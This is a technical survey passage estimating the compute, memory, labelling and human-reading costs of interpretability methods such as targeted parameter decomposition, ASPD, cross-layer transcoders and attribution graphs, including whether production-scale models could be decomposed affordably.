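Bushnaq and colleagues suggested saving compute by decomposing a model only with respect to the text a researcher cares about. Vigouroux and Sharkey developed this into targeted parameter decomposition.

Running the existing method on a narrow dataset without changes doesn't work well. Activations on narrow data cover only some of the directions that occur in ordinary text, and training doesn't constrain what the subcomponents do in the others. When Vigouroux and Sharkey tried it on two short prompts, the subcomponents reproduced the right outputs, but deleting any of them severely disrupted the model on unrelated text.

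The solution uses two streams of text, one of target data and one of general text. For each weight matrix, a Δ-component holds everything the subcomponents don't explain. On the target data, the adversary can delete the Δ-component, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. The Δ-component is always active on general text. The importance penalty applies to both streams, which pushes any mechanism that only general text needs into the Δ-component, where training doesn't have to break it down.

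They tested this on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The run took 7% of the full run's FLOPs because it processed 3.3 billion tokens instead of 13.1 billion and, by their counting rules, needed only an estimated 28% as many FLOPs per token. It needed fewer FLOPs per token because it started with about 6,600 subcomponents instead of 38,912 and used a causal importance function with an estimated 52 million parameters instead of 539 million.

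The CSS decomposition had 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these behaved much like the original on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6) but much less like it on everything else (at least 2). Under adversarial masks, the CSS decomposition had a KL divergence of 0.45, better than the full decomposition, though CSS is a much narrower test than general text.

Each targeted run takes 7% of the compute of a full decomposition, so about 14 runs would take as much as one full decomposition. The targeted method therefore suits a few narrow questions but is a poor way to cover a whole model piece by piece. The results of separate runs also might not fit together. On the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the targeted method found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition of the same model used at least 1,708 on the same text. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute much of the difference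 to the fact that training can merge subcomponents that are always active together on the target data. Some of the saving in compute thus comes from describing the model more coarsely.

A targeted run can also miss duplicate mechanisms. If a model has two ways of producing the same output, the importance penalty favours keeping one and leaving the other in the Δ-component. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of this in the CSS run. Missing a duplicate would matter most when trying to remove knowledge from a model, because the remaining mechanism could still produce the same output. Full decompositions may have the same problem.

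### Decompositions of larger models

Since VPD appeared in April 2026, several groups have decomposed models with more than 67 million parameters, but none has published a successful full VPD decomposition of a model that large. Each group has used narrower data, decomposed fewer matrices or changed the requirements for the parts.

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied their targeted method to a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small, with 85 million parameters excluding its vocabulary table. Using only the numpy and pandas prompts as target data, they found 248 subcomponents. Deleting the subcomponents specific to each prompt stopped the model from completing it with "np" or "pd" and had almost no effect on other text. The run used short sequences and a small causal importance function, so it took an estimated $10^{18}$ FLOPs or less, about a hundredth of the VPD run.

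*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small using 2 billion tokens and four GPUs. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), uses a local loss that only requires the subcomponents of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's own output, so training never runs the later layers with masks. A sparse set of features, learned from the residual stream, determines which subcomponents are active, replacing the large causal importance function. The run took an estimated $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, a fifth of the compute of the VPD run, and decomposed three times as many parameters.

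The local loss saves even more compute on a single matrix deep inside a large model. Cao and colleagues decomposed one attention matrix in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B with both methods. VPD has to run the second half of the model forward and backward for every set of masks, which takes an estimated $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. That is twice the compute of the original VPD run, and it decomposes only one of the model's roughly 250 matrices. ASPD runs only the layers up to the chosen matrix, which takes about $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs.

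VPD also gave poor results there. Cao and colleagues showed a language model judge four pieces of text on which one subcomponent was active and a fifth on which a different subcomponent was active, then asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. With VPD's subcomponents, the judge was right 22% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 20% on a matrix from Gemma 2 2B. With ASPD's, it was right 57% and 62% of the time, respectively.

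This is weaker evidence against VPD than it looks. The comparison used the same main learning rate, adversary's learning rate and importance penalty across all three models, but Bushnaq and colleagues say these settings need extensive tuning on each new model. Cao and colleagues did try adjusting the penalty automatically during training, which did not change their conclusions, but that covers only one of the three settings. The result may reflect how much tuning VPD needs more than how well it works once tuned.

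Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with VPD when they compared it with their own method in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. The original version didn't reproduce their target models' behaviour closely enough for a fair comparison, so they had to replace its output loss with a local one.

Their own method avoids most of the training. It approximates each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, which it finds by solving a series of regression problems on a small sample of activations. On single matrices, it matched the accuracy of transcoders and other baselines with less than 1% of the data they used. Yan and colleagues applied it to one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and to all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 version needed some fine-tuning afterwards because small errors in each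 matrix added up.

The table compares the estimated compute for these runs. Yan and colleagues are missing because their method doesn't fit the same formulas.

| Source and method | Target model | What the run covered | Tokens | Estimated FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues, VPD | 4 layers, 67 million parameters | 24 matrices, general text | 13.1 billion | $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ |
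| Vigouroux and Sharkey, targeted | same model | 24 matrices, CSS | 3.3 billion | $6.7 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey, targeted | 12 layers | all matrices, two prompts | 0.26 billion | up to $10^{18}$ |
| Cao and colleagues, ASPD | GPT-2 small | 72 matrices, general text | 2 billion | $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Cao and colleagues, ASPD | Qwen3-8B | one matrix, general text | 2 billion | $2 \times 10^{19}$ |
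| Cao and colleagues, VPD | Qwen3-8B | one matrix, general text | 2 billion | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ |

The methods that use less compute also guarantee less about the parts they find. Most of VPD's masked passes enforce the requirement that any combination of unimportant subcomponents can be deleted safely. ASPD drops this requirement, and also the requirement that the parts add up to the original weights. Cao and colleagues show that an ordinary transcoder is a special case of their framework, so ASPD takes little compute partly because it is similar to a transcoder. The method of Yan and colleagues uses every part on every input, and finding the few that matter for a task takes a separate search.

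Whether these are real losses depends on the purpose. For editing a model, it may be enough that deleting a part has the intended effect and little else. Cao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B by deleting subcomponents chosen to affect one feature. With ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when random subcomponents were deleted. The figure for VPD was 0.9, though the doubts about its tuning apply here too. Combining explanations of separate inputs into an account of the whole model is harder, because parts that one explanation leaves out must not interfere when another includes them. Bushnaq and colleagues designed the adversarial passes for that purpose, but say it is still unclear how much robustness is needed.

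## The cost of using a finished decomposition

A lab trains a decomposition once, but each use takes additional compute and often someone's time. A company might read features during live conversations with users to monitor what its model represents. A researcher might trace how the model reached its answer to one prompt. Both need to know what the features mean, so someone also has to label the full set of features, called the dictionary.

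### Reading features on live traffic

Finding out which features are active requires a CLT's encoders but not its decoders. As in training, the encoders have to process every feature.

The CLT that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 1B has about 2.1 billion encoder parameters, more than the 1.24 billion in the target model. Computing all its features takes an estimated 4.3 billion FLOPs per token, 1.7 times as many as running the model. Computing them for 9 billion tokens of traffic would take as many FLOPs as training the CLT did. A set of PLTs with the same number of features would need as many FLOPs per token, since its encoders are the same size.

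Reading fewer layers or features reduces compute proportionally. The table gives estimates, including VPD for comparison. The VPD estimate is for the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

| What to read | Parameters to run | FLOPs per token | Relative to running the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT, all 16 layers | 2.1 billion | 4.3 billion | 1.7 |
| CLT, four layers | 537 million | 1.1 billion | 0.43 |
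| CLT, one layer | 134 million | 270 million | 0.11 |
| CLT, 1,000 chosen features | 2 million | 4 million | 0.002 |
| VPD, all subcomponents | 539 million | 1.1 billion | 8 |

A monitor that tracks 1,000 features therefore adds almost nothing to the compute needed to serve the model. This holds for ReLU and JumpReLU, because whether a feature is active doesn't depend on the other features. Under TopK, a feature is active only if it ranks among the largest in its layer, so the monitor has to run the whole layer's encoder unless it uses a fixed threshold as an approximation.

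A lab that chooses features in advance will miss anything unexpected. It also loses much of the transcoder's advantage over a linear probe, a single direction trained to detect a known concept. A probe takes about as much compute to run as one feature. The transcoder is more useful for discovering which directions are worth watching, and a lab can do that on a sample of its traffic. Reading every feature on 1% of tokens would add less than 2% to the compute for serving Llama 3.2 1B.

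Speed matters if the monitor has to act before the user sees the answer. When a model generates text for a single user, the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. At 16 bits per weight, the full set of encoders takes up 4.3 gigabytes. An H100 takes about 1.3 milliseconds to read them, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for the model itself. When many users' tokens are processed together, one read of the weights serves all of them. A lab that only wants to analyse traffic afterwards can save the text and run the encoders in large batches.

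Running the full replacement model also requires the decoders. Dense arithmetic for the decoders would take about 37 billion FLOPs per token, 15 times as many as the target model. Computing only the contributions of the 360 or so active features reduces this to an estimated 13 million. The sparse routine in Draye and colleagues' library can also be used after training.

### Why VPD is harder to monitor

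VPD's causal importance function takes eight times as much compute as its target model. The function's eight transformer layers have to run in full even if the monitor needs the importance of only one subcomponent, so skipping the rest of the output layer would save just 15% of the compute.

A bigger problem for live monitoring is that the function attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so a subcomponent's importance at one token can depend on tokens the model hasn't generated yet. Running the function once on a finished 512-token text takes eight times the target's compute. During generation, each new token can change the results for all the earlier ones, and rerunning the function every time would take about 2,000 times the target's compute.

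Checking how strongly an activation matches a subcomponent's reading direction takes much less compute, only one multiplication and one addition per number in that direction. But a strong match doesn't mean that the subcomponent is necessary for the model's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label the subcomponents, they told it to treat tokens with a strong match but low importance as background. For live monitoring, a causal importance function that reads only earlier tokens would be more practical, but someone would have to train it and check how much accuracy it loses.

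### Tracing one prompt

To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues define the influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell})^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The decoder vectors describe what the source writes at each layer, and the encoder vector describes what the target reads. The matrix $J$ describes how attention and the residual stream carry information from the source to the target. It is a fixed linear map because the method freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers.

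The method finds all the influences on a target with one backward pass through the model, because computing $J$ separately for every pair of features would take far too long. The pass starts from the target's encoder vector and gives a gradient at every earlier layer and token position. Multiplying these gradients by the decoder vectors of the active features gives the influences. The method repeats this for every active feature and for the most likely output tokens, so the number of backward passes grows in proportion to the number of active features. These passes take most of the compute.

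For example, the CLT from Draye and colleagues for Llama 3.2 1B has an estimated 360 active features per token across the model, or about 36,000 for a 100-token prompt.

- active features: $100 \times 360 = 36{,}000$
- backward passes: about 36,000, plus a few for the output tokens
- one backward pass: $2 \times 168\text{ million} \times 100 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs
- whole graph: about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs

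The 168 million is the estimated number of parameters in the model's attention matrices. The gradients don't pass through the MLP layers, because the transcoder features replace them. The estimate assumes that every pass goes through all the layers, although a pass from an early feature can stop sooner. Multiplying the gradients by the decoder vectors adds about 4%.

Building the graph takes about 5,000 times as much compute as running the model on the prompt, but that is only six seconds on an H100 at 20% of its rated peak. Deleting each active feature in turn and rerunning the model would take about seven times as many FLOPs as building the graph, and would show only how each feature affects the output, not how the features affect each other.

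### Longer prompts and denser transcoders

Compute grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt ten times as long has ten times as many active features, and each backward pass covers ten times as many tokens. A 1,000-token prompt would therefore take about 100 times as much compute as a 100-token prompt, or about ten minutes on the same GPU.

Memory is likely to run out first. A table of the influences between 36,000 features takes up 5.2 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry, and one for 360,000 features would take up half a terabyte. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath say it is an open question how to scale attribution graphs to thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens. This limits the graphs' use on AI agents, whose transcripts can easily be that long.

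Building a graph also takes more compute when the transcoder has a higher L0. Lindsey and colleagues advise training with five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should have, which means computing five to ten times as many backward passes. For a finished graph with 150 features per token, the 100-token prompt would need 75,000 to 150,000 passes instead of 36,000. The extra compute is manageable on a small model, but the table of influences would take up 23 to 90 gigabytes.

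### Computing less of the graph

Most features have little influence on the output, so computing the whole graph wastes effort. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph adaptively instead:

1. Run backward passes from the most likely output tokens.
2. Estimate how much each feature influences those outputs, based on the part of the graph computed so far.
3. Run backward passes from the most influential features that have not had one yet.
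4. Update the estimates and repeat until the graph has a set number of explored features.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explored at most 7,500 features per graph because larger graphs didn't fit easily in memory. In the 100-token example, the same limit would cut the number of backward passes by almost four fifths. But the search could miss a feature that acts through other features it has not reached.

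Pruning happens after the graph is built, so it reduces reading time but not the number of backward passes. Ameisen and colleagues first keep the features responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The 100-token graph would still have about 3,600 nodes, too many to read one by one. A ten-token prompt would leave about 360, which helps explain why so many published examples use short prompts.

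### Time and memory in practice

The most widely used open tool for this work is circuit-tracer, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. More memory also makes tracing faster, because the GPU can run more backward passes at once.

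Those figures are low because the library leaves the decoders on disk by default and loads them only when needed. This saves much more memory for CLTs than for PLTs. Hanna and colleagues trained a CLT with 2.5 million features for Gemma 2 2B. At 16 bits, its encoders take up an estimated 12 gigabytes and its decoders 156 gigabytes. The decoders of a PLT set with the same number of features would take up only 12 gigabytes. The CLT's encoders and the model's own 5 gigabytes are together slightly too large for a 15-gigabyte GPU, but *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* describes a circuit-tracer option that also loads the encoders only when needed.

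Timings are harder to find. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone generate a graph for a small open model, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* says the graph arrives "a few seconds later". That fits the six-second estimate, but it is a loose description that doesn't specify the prompt length or hardware. A lab planning thousands of graphs should time a few of its own prompts first, especially if it has to load the decoders from a slow disk.

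### Tracing a prompt with VPD

Producing a useful graph with VPD takes an extra step. Its causal importance function identifies the subcomponents needed to reproduce the model's predictions at every position, and there are often hundreds of them. To study one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues run a new optimisation on its prompt alone to search for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves the prediction. They then use backward passes to measure how these subcomponents influence each other.

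For "The princess lost her crown", Bushnaq and colleagues ran 2,000 optimisation steps to explain why the model predicts "her". Each step used random masks and a four-step adversary, which took about six pairs of forward and backward passes. The whole optimisation took an estimated $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs, which is very little compute, but its roughly 12,000 pairs of passes have to run one after another. At 10 milliseconds per pair, that would take about two minutes. They say the optimisation typically converges within a few hundred steps, so shorter runs may be enough.

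Leaving out the adversary and the random masks would save most of this compute, but the resulting graph wrongly treats many subcomponents as irrelevant. It has six subcomponents instead of 150. Running the model with only those six raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895, and they also worked when the prompt said "lady" instead of "princess". But when an adversary chose how much of the other subcomponents to delete, the probability fell below 0.0005, whereas with the 150-subcomponent graph it fell only to 0.443.

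Saving compute therefore matters little here, but it is tempting to save reading time. Bushnaq and colleagues followed the two strongest pathways in the larger graph and didn't try to understand all 150 subcomponents.

### Labelling the dictionary

Labelling starts with finding text that activates each feature. Draye and colleagues search a large sample, such as 10 million tokens, in one pass. Each worker handles some of the features and keeps a running list of the passages that activate each one most strongly.

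For the Llama CLT, running the model and all the encoders over 10 million tokens takes an estimated $6.8 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, or 0.2% of the compute used for training. Even at the low speed of the training run, this would take about 15 minutes on one H100. An average feature would be active on about 3,400 of those tokens, but a feature that fires once in a million tokens would be active on only about ten. Searching a billion tokens would find more examples of rare features and still take less than a fifth of the training compute.

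Writing the labels takes far more compute. Bushnaq and colleagues labelled the 10,000 subcomponents that fire most often, because the others fired too rarely to label reliably. For each one, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 30 examples of 41 tokens each, along with statistics on the tokens the subcomponent responds to and predicts. Gemini returned a label of about eight words and a short explanation.

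The examples alone come to about 1,200 tokens. With annotations, statistics and instructions, a reasonable assumption is 3,500 input tokens per subcomponent, plus 1,000 output tokens, including the model's reasoning. If $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices in dollars per million tokens, then

$$\text{dollars per million features} = 3{,}500\,p_{\text{in}} + 1{,}000\,p_{\text{out}}$$

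At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, labelling a million features would cost $19,000, and labelling the 10,000 VPD subcomponents would cost $190. With a small model at $0.10 and $0.40, labelling a million features would cost $750. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, so labelling them all would cost about $570,000 at the higher prices or $23,000 at the lower ones.

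Labelling the Llama CLT's million or so features with a 70-billion-parameter open model would take an estimated $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, 17 times as many as training the CLT. An 8-billion-parameter model would still need twice as many as training. For a small target model, labelling can therefore take more compute than any other stage, even though most training budgets leave it out. Testing the labels on new examples takes additional compute.

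Many features may never need a label, so a lab could label features as they appear in the graphs it studies and save the results. At the higher prices, labelling the features in a pruned graph with 300 nodes would cost about $6. The lab would need to study more than 3,000 such graphs before labelling the full million features in advance became cheaper, and more still if the graphs shared features. However, live monitoring and searching the dictionary by topic require labels in advance.

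### The time people spend reading graphs

No one seems to have published measurements of how long people take to understand an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest measuring the time from noticing a new behaviour to finding and validating a correct explanation, but list this as a question for future work.

A rough estimate shows why the measurement would be useful. If a researcher spends two minutes on each node, a graph with 300 nodes takes ten hours. Good labels might cut this to 30 seconds per node, or two and a half hours. At $100 an hour, $6 of labels would then save $750 of labour. With or without labels, the researcher's time costs far more than the few seconds of GPU time needed to compute the graph.

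Researchers still need to look at examples when they have labels. In the graph for the princess prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues found that one subcomponent seemed to matter when the model was about to predict an object pronoun, which its automatic label had missed. Researchers also have to group related features and test their interpretation by changing the model. For example, Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and strengthened those for California, the most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Such a test takes little compute, but someone has to decide which features to change.

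Understanding a general skill requires reading many graphs, because one graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reduced this work by reading only some of its graphs, then writing a rule to find the relevant features in the rest. A feature counted as representing a planned word if it was active at the end of the prompt and either promoted the word or the word appeared in five of the feature's top ten examples. The rule found features similar to those found manually, but the researchers could write it only because they already knew what they were looking for.

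*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a more general approach, which groups a graph's features automatically so that people have fewer things to label. To measure how much labour this saves, researchers would need to time people working with and without the automatic groups and check whether they reach the same explanation.

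## Whether a full production model can be decomposed affordably

Most of the runs covered so far decomposed models far smaller than production models. A few came closer to that scale, and they provide a starting point for estimating how much compute a full decomposition would take.

### The largest efforts so far

*Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's 2024 release for the Gemma 2 models, is the best documented. It has more than 400 sparse autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. *Gemma Scope* puts the training compute at over 20% of GPT-3's, while Google DeepMind has also given it as about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's. The two figures agree:

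- GPT-3: $6 \times 175\text{ billion} \times 300\text{ billion} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, and 20% of that is $6.3 \times 10^{22}$
- Gemma 2 9B: $6 \times 9.2\text{ billion} \times 8\text{ trillion} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, and 15% of that is $6.6 \times 10^{22}$

Adding up the published list of autoencoders gives about $5.8 \times 10^{22}$, assuming five sparsity levels for each.

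That total covers far more than one decomposition. By the same estimate, six locations with million-feature autoencoders account for 30% of it, and training five versions of everything multiplied the compute by five. A single set with 131,072 features for the MLP layers of Gemma 2 9B would take about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, or 0.4% of the model's pretraining compute. A PLT set of the same size would take the same amount of compute.

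Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. To build it, McDougall and colleagues trained over a trillion parameters in total and stored about 110 petabytes of data. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing that data in the cloud would cost about $2.2 million a month. But the release includes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the two smallest models, which have up to 1 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues don't say why they stopped there, but they describe multi-layer models as much more costly to train than single-layer ones. With the same total number of features, a CLT for the 27-billion-parameter model would have an estimated ten times as many parameters as one for the 1-billion-parameter model.

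Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. The largest had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's dimensions, so any compute figure is a guess. If Haiku had 40 layers and a width of 4,096, the CLT would have 2.6 trillion parameters, and training it would have taken about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. If Haiku had half as many layers and half the width, training would have taken about $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, still slightly more than for all of Gemma Scope.

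At least one lab, then, has already paid for a CLT on a production model, although Haiku was the smallest model in its family.

### A hypothetical production model

Consider a target model with 60 layers and a width of 7,168, close to the shape of Kimi K2. Suppose a lab trains transcoders with 131,072 features per layer on 3 billion tokens. The formulas from earlier give:

- PLT parameters: $2 \times 60 \times 131{,}072 \times 7{,}168 \approx 113$ billion
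- PLT training: $6 \times 113\text{ billion} \times 3\text{ billion} \approx 2.0 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs
- CLT parameters: $\frac{60 \times 63}{2} \times 131{,}072 \times 7{,}168 \approx 1.8$ trillion
- CLT training: $6 \times 1.8\text{ trillion} \times 3\text{ billion} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs

These estimates assume dense arithmetic and leave out the runs of the target model, which add about $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs.

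The number of GPU-hours required depends on utilisation. The Llama 3.2 1B run reached about 7.5% of peak, whereas *Gemma Scope* reports 50.8% for an autoencoder with 131,072 features on Google's own chips. So 50% is achievable with good engineering, at least for single-layer dictionaries. The dollar figures below assume an illustrative $3 per H100-hour.

| | PLT set | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOPs | $2.0 \times 10^{21}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ |
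| H100-hours at 50% of peak | 1,100 | 18,000 |
| H100-hours at 7.5% of peak | 7,600 | 120,000 |
| Rental cost | $3,400 to $23,000 | $54,000 to $360,000 |
| Memory for weights, gradients and Adam | 1.4 TB, or 23 GB per layer | 21 TB |
| Activations, 16-bit and uncompressed | 5.2 PB | 5.2 PB |

Pretraining a frontier model takes far more compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under $10^{26}$ operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed a clarification that this includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment there that the largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

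The CLT would take compute equal to 0.03% of $10^{26}$ FLOPs, and the PLT set 0.002%. The real shares are higher because $10^{26}$ is a ceiling. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOPs, the CLT's share would be 0.3%. Kimi K2 is a fairer comparison because its shape matches. It processes each token with about 32 billion of its parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took an estimated $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs. The CLT would take about 1% of that.

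Arithmetic is therefore no obstacle to transcoders of this size, even for an open-model developer with a fraction of Anthropic's budget.

### Memory and storage

The CLT's 21 terabytes would fill the memory of about 270 H100s, with no room left for activations. If half of each chip's memory goes to parameters, the lab needs about 530 H100s at once. At 50% utilisation, they would finish in a day and a half. Network traffic could nearly double that time unless it overlapped with the arithmetic. A university group that could pay for 18,000 GPU-hours spread over a year might be unable to get 530 linked GPUs for even two days.

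PLTs avoid this problem because each layer's transcoder can be trained independently. Each needs about 23 gigabytes of memory, which fits easily on a single H100. Sixty GPUs could train the full set in 19 hours, and far fewer could do it in more time.

Sparse kernels could cut this CLT's FLOPs by a factor of up to 95 but wouldn't reduce its memory use. Letting each feature write only to its own layer and the next three would shrink the CLT to about 280 billion parameters and 3.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of 40 H100s.

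The lab may be able to generate activations as training uses them, instead of storing them. Storing all 5.2 petabytes in the cloud for a month would cost about $100,000 at the earlier price, more than renting the GPUs at 50% utilisation. Goodfire's harvest of activations from Kimi K2 took 480 GPU-hours for 3 billion tokens, or about $1,400 at the price assumed here. At that speed, two eight-GPU servers could produce the roughly 24,500 tokens' worth of activations per second needed to keep up with 530 training GPUs. Every training server would then have to receive 42 gigabytes per second, which is within the capacity of a server with eight 400-gigabit links.

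*Gemma Scope* reached the opposite conclusion, in favour of storage, probably because a company that writes to its own hard drives pays much less per terabyte than one that rents cloud storage.

### How many features a large model needs

Using 131,072 features per layer is only a convention, and the number may well be too low. The common rule of 32 times the width would give 229,000. Spreading Anthropic's 30 million features for Haiku over 60 layers would give half a million per layer, and a larger model presumably represents more concepts than Haiku does.

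The next table varies the number of features and keeps about 380 tokens per feature, near the low end of published runs.

| Features per layer | Total features | Tokens | PLT FLOPs | CLT FLOPs | CLT memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 2 million | 0.75 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{21}$ | 5.3 TB |
| 131,072 | 7.9 million | 3 billion | $2.0 \times 10^{21}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 21 TB |
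| 524,288 | 31 million | 12 billion | $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 85 TB |
| 2,097,152 | 126 million | 48 billion | $5.2 \times 10^{23}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 341 TB |

Quadrupling the features quadruples the memory but multiplies the FLOPs by 16, so compute eventually becomes a serious constraint. With 31 million features, roughly the Haiku recipe applied to a bigger model, a CLT would take 0.5% of $10^{26}$ FLOPs, or about $860,000 of GPU time at 50% utilisation. With 126 million features, it would take 8%, which is more than three weeks even on 8,500 H100s. A PLT set with 126 million features would take only 0.5%.

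Labelling would often cost more than training. At the prices used earlier for a large labelling model, 7.9 million labels would cost about $150,000, nearly three times the cost of the CLT's GPU time at 50% utilisation. A small labelling model would reduce this to about $6,000.

These calculations don't measure how good the transcoders would be. Published work doesn't show how many features a 60-layer model would need even to match the modest accuracy of the largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model. A lab that wants much better fidelity could face costs as high as those in the last row of the table, or higher.

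### Two scenarios for parameter decomposition

Estimating the compute VPD would need at this scale is much harder, because the only complete published run used a 67-million-parameter model. With the usual $12d^2$ parameters per layer, a dense version of the hypothetical model would have about 37 billion parameters, over 500 times as many. Pretraining it on 15 trillion tokens would take $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs.

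One way to extrapolate is to assume that decomposing a model always takes about four times as much compute as pretraining it, as in the published run. Another is to assume that about 13 billion tokens are always enough and that only the compute per token grows. Leaving out the vocabulary table, the published run took about 200 FLOPs per token for each parameter in the decomposed matrices. At that rate, the production model would take $7.4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs per token.

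| Assumption | FLOPs | Multiple of pretraining | H100-hours at 50% | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 times pretraining | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 4 | 7.5 million | $22 million |
| Always 13.1 billion tokens | $9.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.03 | 54,000 | $160,000 |

The two estimates of VPD's compute differ by a factor of more than 100. At the lower estimate, VPD would take only three times as much compute as the CLT and would also cover the attention matrices. At the higher estimate, decomposing a model would take more compute than training it. A model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOPs would take $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs to decompose, which is more than any lab would use for this purpose.

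There is some evidence for each scenario. Transcoder runs have used between a few hundred million and a few tens of billions of tokens, even on target models trained on trillions, so decomposition doesn't obviously require a fixed share of the pretraining text. But a larger model has more parts to learn. At the published ratio of subcomponents to width and depth, the hypothetical model would have about 5.5 million subcomponents, compared with 38,912 in the published run. If each one needs as many tokens as in that run, the lab would need about 1.8 trillion tokens and a total of $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, which almost exactly matches the higher estimate. However, the published run used about 340,000 tokens per starting subcomponent, while CLT runs use several hundred per feature, so it seems unlikely that VPD needs so many.

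The compute required could also fall outside this range. Both estimates assume that the causal importance function stays about 19 times as large as the matrices it helps decompose, which makes it a 700-billion-parameter network. A wider function would require more compute, while a smaller one or a better adversary could reduce the amount needed.

Memory would also be tight. The subcomponents and the causal importance function, with their gradients and Adam's averages, would take about 14 terabytes if stored at 32 bits, as in the earlier VPD estimate. The adversary's masks would need another 3 terabytes if the batch stayed the same size.

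A lab could narrow the range of estimates without decomposing a frontier model. Decomposing a model with a billion parameters on 13 billion tokens would take an estimated 1,500 H100-hours, or about $4,400, before tuning. If the result were as sparse and as robust to adversarial masks as the decomposition of the small model, the fixed-token assumption would look much more plausible. If it were clearly worse and kept improving with more text, that would be evidence against the assumption. If decomposition instead took four times the pretraining compute, it would cost about $120,000 for the same model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens.

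Even small trials can be too expensive for an individual. *SVD and VPD*, a post on a personal site, describes a planned 50,000-step VPD run that its author stopped after 11,800 steps because of the compute cost. The post estimates that a decomposition good enough for a paper would need 200,000 steps and a larger causal importance function.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest open models, including Kimi K2, use a mixture of experts in each layer instead of a single MLP. The experts are separate MLPs, and a small network called the router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer and uses eight of them on each token, plus one that is always active.

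The transcoder formulas don't depend on the number of experts, because a transcoder only maps a layer's input vector to its output vector. A trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model therefore takes no more compute per feature than a dense model of the same width and depth. This makes the earlier estimates look manageable for Kimi K2, but they probably assume too few features. Each expert has 2,048 neurons, for a total of about 790,000 per layer. A transcoder with 131,072 features would have about a sixth as many features as the layer has neurons, though transcoders are meant to have more features than neurons.

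A dense layer of this width has about 28,700 neurons, so the hypothetical PLT has 4.6 features per neuron. Keeping that ratio for Kimi K2 would take 3.6 million features per layer. If the number of training tokens grew in proportion, training the PLTs would take an estimated $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, half as many as pretraining Kimi K2. A CLT would take eight times as many as pretraining and have almost 50 trillion parameters. Even after training, running all the encoders on a token would take nearly 50 times as many FLOPs as running the model, because the model skips most of its experts while the encoders have to compute every feature.

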